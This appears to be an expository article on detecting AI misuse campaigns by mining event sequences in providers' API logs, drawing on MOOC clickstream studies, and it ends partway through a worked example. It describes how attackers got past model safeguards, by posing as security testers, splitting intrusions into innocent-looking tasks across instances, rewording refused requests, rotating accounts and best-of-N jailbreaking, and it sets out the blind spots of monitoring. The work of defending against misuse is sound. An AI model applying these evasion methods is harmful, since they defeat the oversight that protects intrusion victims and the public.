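# Mining event sequences in AI service logs for early signs of misuse campaigns

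## Misuse campaigns and the logs they leave

Companies that sell access to AI models log what their customers' accounts do. Most of the logged activity is ordinary work, but a small part belongs to misuse campaigns. A misuse campaign is a sustained effort by one actor to use an AI service for a prohibited end, such as breaking into computer networks or flooding social media with invented news, often over many sessions or accounts. Its many steps tend to follow an order. For example, an intruder surveys a network before entering it, and enters it before copying anything out. If the order is distinctive enough, a program that analyzes the logs could detect the campaign before the steps that do most of the harm.

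Education researchers already mine students' clicks in lecture videos for short sequences associated with passing or failing a quiz. No AI company or university group appears to have published a similar study of logs from a working AI service. The evidence therefore has to come from closely related methods and from what AI companies have disclosed about the campaigns they caught.

### What an AI service records

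Programs reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests from one piece of software to another and receiving answers. A customer opens an account with the provider and creates one or more keys, long secret strings of characters. The customer's software attaches a key to every request, and the provider uses it to decide whom to bill and what to allow. People who use a chat website also have accounts, but they never handle a key.

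Many of these interfaces do not carry the conversation over from one request to the next, so the customer's software resends all of it with each new request. A session is a run of requests that continue one conversation or piece of work. Where the interface does not mark sessions, an analyst has to choose a rule for separating them, such as starting a new session after half an hour without requests, and the resulting sequences depend on that rule.

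An agent is an AI system that works in a loop with little human help. The model selects an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which selects the next action. Most actions are tool calls, which instruct the software to search the web, open a file or run a command. An agent can send several requests a second for hours, compared with perhaps one message a minute from a person chatting with a model, and no person reads most of the agent's requests.

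A typical log record of a request contains the time, the account and API key, the network address the request came from, the model, the amount of input and output text, any tools the model called, and whether the request ended in an answer, an error or a refusal. Many providers also run safety classifiers, models that recognize prohibited content, and can store a classifier's score with the record. An event is a logged action, such as a request, a refusal, a tool call or a change of model, together with its time and account. An event sequence lists the events of one session, account or group of accounts in chronological order.

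Providers may delete the text of conversations after a time, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a platform for virologists and other life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve. The platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service to hide the content. A method that needs only the record of events, without the text, would have an advantage in such a case, as long as the provider keeps that record.

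Events alone can also be ambiguous, as another case in the same report shows. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security unit on people the unit wanted to keep quiet. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The events were a request, a refusal, a second request and an answer. A nurse would leave the same four events if Claude mistakenly refused her innocent question about drug doses, then answered after she explained why she was asking.

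Accounts also don't always correspond to single actors. Anthropic found that one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated political news, using a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts each time. In another case, an account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys, which mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. Analysts have to identify which events belong to an actor before they can study the order of that actor's actions, and in all three cases grouping events by account number would group them incorrectly.

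### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented campaign hidden in reasonable-looking requests is an intrusion operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs code as an agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases. People picked the targets and approved the main transitions, such as the move from examining a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter public post, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion.

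Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. To get around this training, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defenses. They also built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to the report, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". This is believable because security testers also scan networks and check passwords, and the attackers relied on the same open-source tools. The framework tracked each attack's progress and used results from many sessions to set the next task.

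The disguise cannot have been perfect, because Anthropic also lists tasks that are hard to explain as part of a defensive test, such as leaving a hidden account in a victim's database and sorting the stolen records by their intelligence value. A good enough reviewer of single sessions might have flagged one of these. But they come late in the sequence, when the intruder is already inside, and the earlier tasks resemble honest work. A detector that judges each request alone is therefore weakest early on, when a warning would be most useful.

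The report says only that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, gave a little more detail in written testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic runs several detection systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are hand-written descriptions of text or code that security staff want to find. One of these systems triggered an immediate human investigation within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them.

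Neither document identifies the system that detected the campaign or what it matched, so the case doesn't prove that the order of events exposed the campaign. Neither describes how the investigators combined evidence from separate sessions, either. We can safely infer that they did combine it, since nobody could count thirty targets, or estimate how the attackers divided the work between people and machine, from a single conversation. This fits the procedure on the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, in which investigators review activity after an alert or a tip, and the review leads to a ban.

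Some of the evidence that the report cites could come from log records containing only timestamps and text counts. To show that an agent was doing the work, Anthropic points to the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests, and the large gap between the amount of data that went into the model and the amount of text that came out, which suggested a machine processing stolen files rather than a person asking for explanations. The public post originally gave the tempo as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. A software firm running many coding agents also sends requests at that pace and feeds in far more text than it gets back, so these signals can show that requests are automated but not what the automation is for.

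A later study gives a reason to examine how the steps connect, as well as how many there are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The espionage group had used 30 techniques. The median account had used 16, and several accounts rated low risk in the study had used more than 30. A count of techniques would have placed the espionage group, the most dangerous actor in the collection, among dozens of middling ones. The researchers argue that the group stood out for how it chained the stages together and let the agent decide what to do next.

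This supports mining sequences, but only weakly. The explanation comes after the fact and relies on one actor. The study's risk score also includes the actor's threat profile and the harm done, so an actor that breached government agencies would score high however it arranged its steps. All 832 accounts were banned, so the comparison leaves out hired security testers, who chain the same stages with their clients' permission and are the people a detector would most easily mistake for attackers.

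Misuse outside hacking can also be hard to detect from a single exchange. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says the deception and the money-making were not visible in any single exchange. The volume was visible when activity was added up across accounts.

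Adding up events does not always help, though. A Kenyan operator in the same report had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, meant to pass for the spontaneous opinions of ordinary citizens. The operator used the same workflow and word-for-word template to advertise retail brands. The order of events in the propaganda and the marketing would be more or less the same, so only the content, or knowledge of who was asking, could distinguish them. Anthropic learned of the operation from a tip by OpenAI.

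### How to score a detector

A detector produces flags. A flag is an automatic alert that sends a session, an account or a group of accounts for review or restriction. Take an invented provider with 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to misuse campaigns, and a detector that flags 239 accounts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
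| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are involved in misuse, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. Recall is the share of misuse accounts that the detector flags, 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, 199 out of 9,950, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are involved in misuse, 40 out of 239, or about 17 percent. Because misuse is so rare, about five of every six accounts that reviewers receive are innocent, even though the detector's recall and false positive rate look good.

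Measures such as recall can be computed over sessions, accounts or whole campaigns, and the results depend on which unit is counted. If a detector catches one account in a campaign spread over 29, its recall for that campaign is 100 percent when counted by campaign and about 3 percent when counted by account.

In a real service, nobody can fill in the whole table. Investigators can complete the first column by looking into every flagged account, but the ten missed accounts sit among 9,751 harmless ones, and a random check of a few hundred would probably find none of them. The study by Guru and colleagues has the same limit. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic's safeguards or investigators had already caught, and only those with enough detail to classify, so it provides little evidence about the campaigns that went undetected.

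### Two differences from a classroom

The method comes from online courses, and one difference between courses and AI services may limit how well it carries over. Students seldom try to defeat the analysis, since they have no reason to rewind a lecture less often because a researcher is counting. The operators of a misuse campaign have every reason to change their behavior once they learn what gets them caught. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and the developers had already built in a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A pattern learned from last year's campaigns may therefore describe only the actors who have not yet adapted.

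The other difference is that failing a quiz is much more common than misuse, so a course researcher has plenty of failures to learn from, and a modest pattern can be useful. If three students in ten fail, then a student who shows a pattern twice as common among those who fail as among those who pass has a nearly even chance of failing. At the invented provider above, an equally strong pattern would raise the chance that an account is involved in misuse from 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. The true base rate at a large AI company could be lower or higher than 0.5 percent. Anthropic's reports give the number of accounts it has banned or studied, but not their share of all accounts.

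## How researchers mine video clickstreams in online courses

Platforms for massive open online courses (MOOCs) log each click that a student makes in a lecture video. This record is a clickstream, the sequence of events a person produces by clicking in a website or video player. In *Mining MOOC Clickstreams*, Brinton, Buccapatnam and colleagues (2015) searched the clickstreams of two MOOCs for motifs, which are short runs of actions that recur across many students. They then tested whether each motif was more common before correct or incorrect quiz answers. An analyst of AI service logs would call these motifs patterns. The support of a pattern is the share of sequences in which it occurs.

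Both courses were about networks, and the researchers had taught them on Coursera. One went through the mathematics in 92 videos that averaged 17 minutes, and the other introduced the subject without calculus in 115 videos that averaged 5 minutes. A multiple-choice question followed each video or, in the introductory course, sometimes a group of up to four videos. The researchers analyzed the data in pairs, each consisting of one student and the video material before one question. For each pair, they had the student's clicks and knew whether the student's first answer was right.

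The researchers discarded every pair whose record contained an empty entry, a stalled video or an error. This left less than a quarter of the pairs in each course: 26,250 of about 122,500 in the mathematical course and 36,464 of about 149,000 in the introductory one. If students with bad internet connections watch differently, the motifs mainly describe students with better connections. An AI provider could not discard records this freely, because errors and refusals may help reveal a misuse campaign.

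### From clicks to symbols

The video player logged four kinds of click: play, pause, skip and change of speed. Brinton and colleagues separated forward skips from backward ones, and distinguished between speeding up, slowing down and returning to normal speed. They also inserted events for the viewing between clicks. If a student skips ahead while the video is running and then watches for a minute, the raw log has no event for that minute because the student never presses play.

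Next they merged clicks of the same kind less than five seconds apart, reasoning that someone who taps "skip" four times in a row is looking for one place in the video. They left out pauses of more than 20 minutes, since the student had probably gone off to do something else.

Finally, the researchers sorted the durations of each kind of event in a course and divided them at the quartiles into four equal-sized groups. In the introductory course, a pause was short below 4.5 seconds, medium up to 19, medium-long up to 59 and long above that. The cut points in the mathematical course were 10, 32 and 102 seconds. A 25-second pause was therefore medium-long in the introductory course but medium in the mathematical one, and each symbol recorded how an action compared with what was usual in that course.

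Viewing events were coded with 18 symbols: three lengths of play, four lengths each of pause, backward skip and forward skip, and three changes of speed. A long play became several symbols in a row. In the introductory course, for example, 550 seconds of uninterrupted watching became two medium-long plays and a medium one.

### How MEME finds motifs

Brinton and colleagues assigned a letter to each symbol and ran the resulting strings through MEME, a program that finds motifs in DNA, RNA and proteins. *The MEME Suite* (Bailey, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) explains that a biological motif is a short pattern that evolution has conserved, such as the place where a protein attaches to DNA. MEME suits the task because it can find motifs without a list of what to look for.

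The program assumes that every stretch of *w* symbols comes from one of two sources. The background source draws each symbol independently, at the rate at which it occurs in the data as a whole. The motif source has separate rates for each position. It might produce a medium play 70 percent of the time in first position, for example, and a forward skip 80 percent of the time in second position. Write *b*(*x*) for the background rate of symbol *x*, and *pᵢ*(*x*) for its rate at position *i* of the motif. The two sources then produce a given stretch *x₁ … x_w* with these probabilities:

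*M* = *p₁*(*x₁*) × *p₂*(*x₂*) × … × *p_w*(*x_w*)

*B* = *b*(*x₁*) × *b*(*x₂*) × … × *b*(*x_w*)

If the motif source produces a share λ of all stretches, the probability that it produced this one is λ*M* / (λ*M* + (1 − λ)*B*).

MEME estimates both the motif's rates and the places where it occurs by expectation-maximization, which alternates two steps. The first step starts from a guess at the rates and calculates, for every stretch of the data, the probability that it is an occurrence of the motif. The second recalculates the rates from all the stretches, weighting each by its probability. MEME repeats both steps with the new rates until the estimates settle. It finds one motif at a time and removes it before looking for the next. According to *MODSIDE*, a paper on a motif-finding pipeline, methods of this type are fast but tend to get stuck on a solution that is best only among similar solutions.

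Brinton and colleagues searched for motifs 4 to 10 symbols long and kept those with an E-value of at most 0.05. *Identification of Family Specific Fingerprints in β-Lactamase Families*, a study of bacterial enzymes, defines the E-value as the number of equally strong motifs of the same width expected in random sequences of similar size. A low E-value shows that a run of clicks recurs more often than the frequency of its symbols would predict, but not whether the run is associated with right answers. Low E-values are also fairly easy to get with this data, because the researchers filled the time between clicks with plays and pauses. As a result, a play will usually follow a pause, and the background model does not account for that regularity.

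With few examples, the E-value can also make a real pattern look like chance. Bailey and colleagues describe a search for a motif in five proteins of the malaria parasite. MEME found the motif, and laboratory work confirmed its function, but its E-value was 4.3, far above any usual limit. An analyst who knew of only five misuse campaigns of a given type could miss a real pattern for the same reason.

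MEME also doesn't allow inserted or missing symbols in a motif, so one extra pause in the middle breaks the match. GLAM2, another program in the same suite, does allow them.

A motif from the introductory course shows what comes out:

Pl2 [Sf3 Sf2] Pl1 [Sf3 Sf2]

"Pl" stands for play, "Sf" stands for a forward skip, and the digit gives the length category. Square brackets list the symbols that each appeared in that position at least a quarter of the time, with the most common first. With the course's cut points, the student watches for 12 to 71 seconds, jumps ahead by 10 to 82 seconds, watches for less than 12 seconds, and jumps ahead by 10 to 82 seconds again. Brinton and colleagues call this skimming.

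### Which motifs went with right and wrong answers

The search found 87 motifs in the mathematical course and 123 in the introductory one. All of them contained plays, so the researchers grouped them by the most frequent other event and interpreted the four groups as four behaviors. Reflecting is alternating between playing and pausing. Revising is watching a passage and skipping back over roughly the same passage. Skimming is repeatedly skipping ahead with little watching in between, and speeding is watching at a faster rate. For each behavior and course, the table shows the motif whose frequency differed most clearly before right and wrong answers, among those Brinton and colleagues printed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the motif were equally common before both.

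| Behavior | Course | Support before wrong answers | Support before right answers | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflecting | Mathematical | 9.3% | 11.6% | 0.0004 |
| Reflecting | Introductory | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.02 |
| Revising | Mathematical | 6.6% | 8.3% | 0.002 |
| Revising | Introductory | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.01 |
| Skimming | Mathematical | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.005 |
| Skimming | Introductory | 9.7% | 7.0% | 0.0002 |
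| Speeding | Mathematical | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.005 |
| Speeding | Introductory | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.0001 |

Revising was associated with correct answers in both courses, and skimming with incorrect ones. Neither result was obvious beforehand, because a student may rewind to memorize a point or because the lecture is confusing, and a student who skips ahead may already know the material. Speeding was associated with correct answers in the mathematical course but incorrect ones in the introductory course. The researchers suggest that students who sped through the mathematical course may have already known the material, and that watching quickly may have hurt students in the introductory course.

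Some of these differences may be due to chance. In 210 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten motifs would pass even if none were related to the answers. A strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of motifs tested in the course. Of the motifs in the table, reflecting in the mathematical course and skimming and speeding in the introductory course would still pass, but revising would fail in both. The test also treats every student-video pair as independent, although the same students appear repeatedly.

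The skimming result is the best argument for paying attention to order. An earlier study by Brinton and Chiang counted the forward skips in each sequence and found no association between the total and whether answers were right or wrong. The skimming motifs, which specify what comes between the skips, did have an association with the answers. But the motifs also include the lengths of the events, and the researchers report that motifs built from event types alone did not reveal the same associations. The gain therefore comes from order and duration together, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

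Even so, the researchers judged the motifs too weak to predict individual answers, for two reasons. The most common motif, a run of nine alternating plays and pauses in the mathematical course, occurred in only 28.5 percent of sequences. The estimated chance of a right answer was also within 3.3 percentage points of 50 percent for every motif.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the printed estimates all equal 50 percent plus the difference between the two supports. This keeps the estimate for a rare motif close to 50 percent, however unevenly the motif is split between wrong and right answers. A better measure for rare patterns is the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more often a motif occurs before wrong answers than before right ones. For the speeding motif in the introductory course, it is 3.5 percent divided by 1.9 percent, or about 1.8. A quarter of the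 answers in that course were wrong, but the share would be about 38 percent among students who showed the speeding motif and about 32 percent among those who showed the skimming motif. A teacher could use that information. The main obstacle is low support. The speeding motif occurred in only 2.3 percent of sequences, so a teacher relying on it would miss nearly everyone who was about to answer wrongly.

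### Predicting answers from positions in the video

For prediction, Brinton and colleagues instead cut each video into equal intervals and listed the intervals in the order the student visited them. With 15-second intervals, a student who watches the first 50 seconds and then jumps to 3:20 produces the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 13, 14 and so on.

The simplest of their three models uses only how often students visit each interval. It calculates one set of visit rates from students who answered right and another from those who answered wrong. For a new student, it multiplies the rates of all the intervals visited, once with each set, weights each result by how common that outcome is for the video, and picks the likelier one. The second model uses transitions instead of visits. From each interval, a student can go back, stay, move to the next or jump ahead. The third adds the time spent in each interval.

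The baseline used no click data and predicted a right answer as often as students of that video had answered right. In the mathematical course, the baseline was correct 51 percent of the time and the three models 56 to 57 percent. In the introductory course, the figures were 53 and 59 percent. All three models performed about equally well, and their improvements over the baseline were statistically significant.

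The baseline is easy to beat, though. Over a whole course, always guessing that a student would answer correctly would be right 66 or 75 percent of the time, depending on the course. That rule would never find a struggling student, so the researchers required each model, during tuning, to recognize at least a quarter of the wrong answers. An improvement of five or six points shows that clicks carry information about learning, but the models are still far from reliable for judging an individual student.

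Positions probably help because some parts of a video matter more than others for the question that follows. Using them also ties each model to one video. The researchers could test only 24 videos in one course and 32 in the other, because the rest had fewer than 100 right or fewer than 100 wrong answers. A new video has no answers, so nobody can build its model until many students have answered its question. Motifs do not depend on a particular video and could be reused elsewhere, which makes them closer to what an AI provider would need.

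### Predicting dropout from hand-made groups of clicks

A year earlier, Sinha, Jermann and colleagues (2014), in *Your click decides your fate*, used short runs of clicks to predict who would abandon a course. Their data came from a 2012 Coursera course on functional programming with 48 videos. They kept only viewing sessions in which the video ran to its end, because the platform did not record when a student left partway. This gave them 222,021 sessions by 21,952 students.

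Sinha and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent runs of four clicks and sorted some of them by hand into seven behaviors, including rewatching, skipping, and fast and slow watching. They then scored how closely each student's sequence resembled the runs for each behavior. A sequence with an extra click in the middle of a run, or with two clicks in reverse order, still got a partial score. This makes the method more tolerant of such differences than MEME, but it depends on the researchers' opinion of what each run means. Brinton and colleagues object that play, skip back, play, skip back cannot count as revising unless one knows how far the student went back, which the runs did not record.

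Sinha and colleagues then weighted the seven behaviors and summed them into an index of how hard a student seemed to be working on a video, with rewatching near the top and skipping near the bottom. To predict dropout, they tracked three quantities from video to video: this index, the time the student was engaged and the proportion of the video played. On 14,306 students, of whom 9,596 dropped out, the prediction was correct 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for predicting that everyone would leave. It missed 14 percent of those who left. The accuracy and miss rate together imply that it also wrongly predicted that roughly three in ten of those who stayed would leave.

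A separate survival analysis found that students whose index was one standard deviation above average were about 37 percent less likely to drop out. Students who went from little rewatching to a lot were 33 percent less likely to drop out.

This result looks much better than the one for predicting quiz answers, partly because the task is easier. The model used a student's behavior over many videos, while Brinton and colleagues used a single video. Its inputs also included the last video a student watched before leaving. By then the student may have stopped paying attention, so the model may only be detecting that the student is already leaving. Even an accurate warning may come too late to help at that point. Sinha and colleagues trained and tested the model on one course, so their results don't show how well it would work on another.

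### Whether models carry over to new courses

A detector of misuse campaigns has to work on campaigns that its designers have not seen. The closest question in education is whether a model built on some courses works on another. The motif studies offer little evidence on this. Brinton and colleagues mined their two courses separately, but one motif, a medium play and a long pause repeated once, turned up in both. In the mathematical course it was equally common before right and wrong answers, at 13 percent. In the introductory course it was somewhat more common before wrong ones. Unless the second result is a fluke, the motif had a different meaning in each course, even though the courses had the same instructors and related subjects.

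Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly with models that use counts and averages, such as the number of videos a student watched or days since the last click. *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* (Whitehill, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of training on 40 Harvard courses. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model can tell a randomly chosen student who drops out from one who earns a certificate, which is 50 percent for random guessing. Models trained and tested on the same course scored 90 percent, but such training is impossible while a course is still running because nobody knows yet who will drop out. Models trained instead on which students had been active in the past week scored 87 percent, and this method does not require a model from another course.

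Swamy, Marras and Käser (2022), in *Meta Transfer Learning for Early Success Prediction in MOOCs*, found that models transfer better to a new course when they are trained on many courses instead of one. They used 26 courses with 145,714 enrollments and predicted, 40 percent of the way through a course, who would pass. They first excluded about half the students, whose failure was already plain from their grades in the first two weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passing and failing students that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent. Models trained on one course scored 51 to 65 percent on six other courses. A model trained on 20 courses scored 56 to 80 percent on the same six, and about 70 percent on the two that had no earlier run in the training data.

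Two of the six courses remained hard to predict, and both had few quizzes. On one, a functional programming course with three quizzes, even a model trained on data from the course's own students scored 51 percent. The researchers suspect that quiz activity provides much of the useful signal. If so, video clicks alone may be a poor guide to who passes.

*Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017), a survey, cites more encouraging evidence. In work by Wang and Chen, a model performed almost as well when moved between courses. In two other studies, the most useful measures stayed the same across different platforms, though the survey calls for more research before anyone relies on the second finding. Whether models transfer is still an open question in 2026. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) compares 14 models on students from seven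 course modules, but all seven appear in both the training and the test data, and it lists transfer between modules as future work.

Transfer is difficult partly because clicks depend on the lecture as well as the student. Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026), in *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, took 77 million video events from 66 courses and predicted, from the video alone, when unusually many students would pause, rewind or skip. The 5 percent of moments that their model ranked highest for rewinding were six times as likely as random moments to be real peaks. In most fields, the model lost only a little accuracy when its training data contained no courses from that field. So the link between material and clicks carries over fairly well, at least among technical subjects on one university's platform. That link complicates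 the study of individual students, because a course full of difficult formulas will produce many rewinds from good and bad students alike. In an AI service, the customer's software would have a similar effect, since two honest customers with different programs can produce very different event sequences.

Rules and incentives also change behavior. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) covers 389 students in three computer science courses at two German universities. One university gave bonus points for exercises. The other required a minimum number of points for admission to the exam, and its students tended to stop handing in exercises once they had enough. A drop in activity could therefore be a sign of trouble at the first university, but at the second it could mean that the student had met the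 requirement.

The researchers trained models on weekly measures, such as how long before a deadline a student started work, to predict which students would fail or barely pass. A model made of many decision trees was almost perfect on the course it was trained on, with an AUC of 94 to 100 percent. A simpler regression model reached only 73 to 81 percent on its own course but transferred better to other courses. When trained on one of the two courses at the same university and tested on the other, it gave useful predictions early in the semester. Across universities, all the models did only about as well as guessing.

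Much of that failure came from the difference in base rates. In the two courses at the first university, 62 and 56 percent of students were at risk, against 14 percent at the second. A model trained at the first university therefore overestimated the risk at the second, and a standard correction of its probabilities did not fix this. When Schwerter and colleagues adjusted the warning cutoff to fit the new course's share of at-risk students, performance improved considerably but never reached the level of the original course. They acknowledge that it is optimistic to assume this share is known in advance. A university can at least count its failures after the exam and set a better cutoff for the next year, whereas an AI provider never gets a complete count of the misuse campaigns it missed.

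## From API logs to patterns that separate misuse from ordinary use

To repeat the course studies on its own logs, an AI provider would need to turn each account's activity into symbols, search for recurring patterns, and compare how often each pattern occurs in misuse and in ordinary use. Computer scientists developed methods for these steps using shop records, telephone alarms and schoolchildren's clicks. No provider appears to have published an alphabet of symbols for AI logs, so any alphabet is still a proposal.

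### Turning requests into symbols

Brinton and colleagues could build their 18 symbols from the kind and length of each click. A request to an AI model is open text, and two requests with identical log records may concern a cake recipe and a burglary. Some symbols can come straight from the record, but most need a classifier to label the text. A workable alphabet might look like this:

| Event | Where the symbol comes from | Likely confusion |
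|---|---|---|
| Request on a given topic | Classifier applied to the text | Attacking a network and testing its defenses |
| Refusal | Status field, or classifier applied to the answer | Answers that help with half the request |
| Reworded request | Comparison with recently refused requests | Corrected typing errors |
| Tool call | Record, plus a classifier for the commands | A tester and an intruder running the same scanner |
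| Change of model | Record | Changes made by the provider itself |
| Bulk job | Count of near-identical requests in an hour | Product descriptions for a shop |
| Time gap | Timestamps | A lunch break and the end of a project |

Even a symbol that needs no classifier, such as one for a change of model, can mislead. When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to its Fable 5 model about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system can pass the request to a different model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. If these automatic switches had the same symbol as switches customers make deliberately, an innocent customer would seem to be trying different models to find one that would answer.

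Education researchers have faced a milder form of the encoding problem. In *A Contextualized, Differential Sequence Mining Method to Derive Students' Learning Behavior Patterns*, Kinnebrew, Loretz and Biswas studied Betty's Brain, a program in which pupils learn a science topic by teaching it to a computer character. The researchers dropped details such as cursor position and merged actions that differed only in form. They then gave an action one symbol if it concerned the same content as any of the last few actions, and a different symbol if it did not. They replaced each run of repeated actions with a single symbol meaning "many".

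Both devices would be useful for AI logs. A reworded request resembles one the model refused a few events earlier, so a program can look for it within a short stretch of the log. The symbol for "many" would help with best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Without the symbol, a mining program would report one pattern for two attempts, another for three, and so on into the hundreds.

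The symbols also need the right level of detail. "Tool call" is so broad that nearly every agent produces it all day, while the exact text of a command may never recur. Twenty symbols allow 160,000 different runs of four events, and 200 symbols allow 1.6 billion, most of which no account would produce. Ye, Kinnebrew and Biswas (2014) extended the Betty's Brain work with a method that automatically chooses the level of detail from a hierarchy of actions. For hacking, the ATT&CK catalogue that Guru and colleagues used could serve as the hierarchy, since it groups individual techniques under broader stages of an attack.

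Classifier errors carry over into the sequences. If a classifier labels each event correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, all four events in a four-event pattern are labeled correctly only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Independent errors mostly make a real pattern look rarer. Errors that depend on the user are worse because they can create a pattern. A classifier that handles Bengali poorly might label a Bengali pharmacist's routine questions as reworded attempts to obtain drugs, and the mining program would count those errors as the pharmacist's behavior.

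*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get past refusals as a kind of misuse that AI applications should monitor. The position paper argues for logging but doesn't measure how often honest users also make such attempts.

### Sessions, accounts and groups of accounts

The analyst also has to decide which events to combine into a sequence. A session usually concerns one task, which makes it easy to interpret, but the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided its attacks among many sessions. Grouping events by account can show work spread over several days, but not the combined activity of a man who rotates through 29 accounts. To see that, the analyst would have to group accounts that share a payment card, a network address or a prompt template. This could link unrelated users, since thousands of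 students may share one university's network address.

The choice of unit can determine whether a pattern appears in the data. If four accounts each carry out one step of a four-step pattern, its support is zero when counted by account, even though the group completes the pattern. Large units, however, contain so many events that almost any short pattern will appear in them.

### Events that the provider never sees or soon deletes

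Zhang and colleagues divide the work of a typical AI application into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the delivery of the answer. The application's own software handles most of these stages, including finding tools, running them and assembling prompts. The model provider sees the prompts it receives and the responses it returns, so it knows when the model asked for a tool but learns what the tool did only if the software sends back the result. The provider sees even less when customers go through a reseller, because all their requests arrive under the reseller's keys.

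Other events happen outside the provider's service. An actor can run a downloaded model on private computers or, like the developers of the virologists' platform, arrange to send a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. An actor who consistently did either would leave Anthropic with a log of acceptable requests and no refusals.

Providers also delete much of what they see. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Both companies let approved business customers choose zero retention.

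Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series, on the grounds that some misuse can be detected only across many requests (*Covered Models*, current in November 2026). Eligible customers can still use the Fable models with zero retention until a new arrangement replaces this exception.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer's staff. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar approach, with a system that looks for misuse across related interactions.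 OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of an alert.

Systems like these can search for patterns the provider already knows. Finding new ones is harder, because the provider's analysts can't examine the sequences, and neither announcement mentions pooling customers' data for that purpose.

A 30-day retention window would probably have been long enough for the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected and mapped in under four weeks. In a slower campaign, the record of the first steps would be gone before the last ones took place. A provider could avoid this by encoding each request as symbols on arrival and keeping the symbols after deleting the text. Anthropic already keeps part of such a record, since it retains safety classifier results even under zero-retention agreements. However, the provider has to choose the alphabet of symbols in advance, because an analyst who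 later wants a new symbol can't compute it from deleted text.

### Counting support and pruning the search

A sequence contains a pattern if the pattern's events occur in it in the same order, with or without other events in between. Each sequence counts once toward the pattern's support, however often the pattern occurs in it.

Mining programs do not have to check every possible pattern, because a pattern can never have higher support than a shorter pattern inside it. For example, any account that shows a refusal, a reworded request and another refusal must also show the first two of these events. Once a pattern falls below the minimum support, the program can skip every longer pattern that contains it.

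Even so, earlier programs had to build and count a great many candidates. They combined the frequent patterns of one length into candidates one event longer, scanned the whole database to count them, and repeated the process for the next length. Pei, Han and colleagues (2004), in *Mining Sequential Patterns by Pattern-Growth*, calculate that 1,000 frequent events would produce 1,499,500 candidates of length two, including pairs of simultaneous events. Their algorithm, PrefixSpan, extends each pattern only with events that follow it somewhere in the data.

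Take four invented sessions, in which R is a refusal, W a reworded request, A an answered request and T a tool call:

| Session | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 | R W R W |
| 2 | A R W T |
| 3 | R A W R |
| 4 | A T A T |

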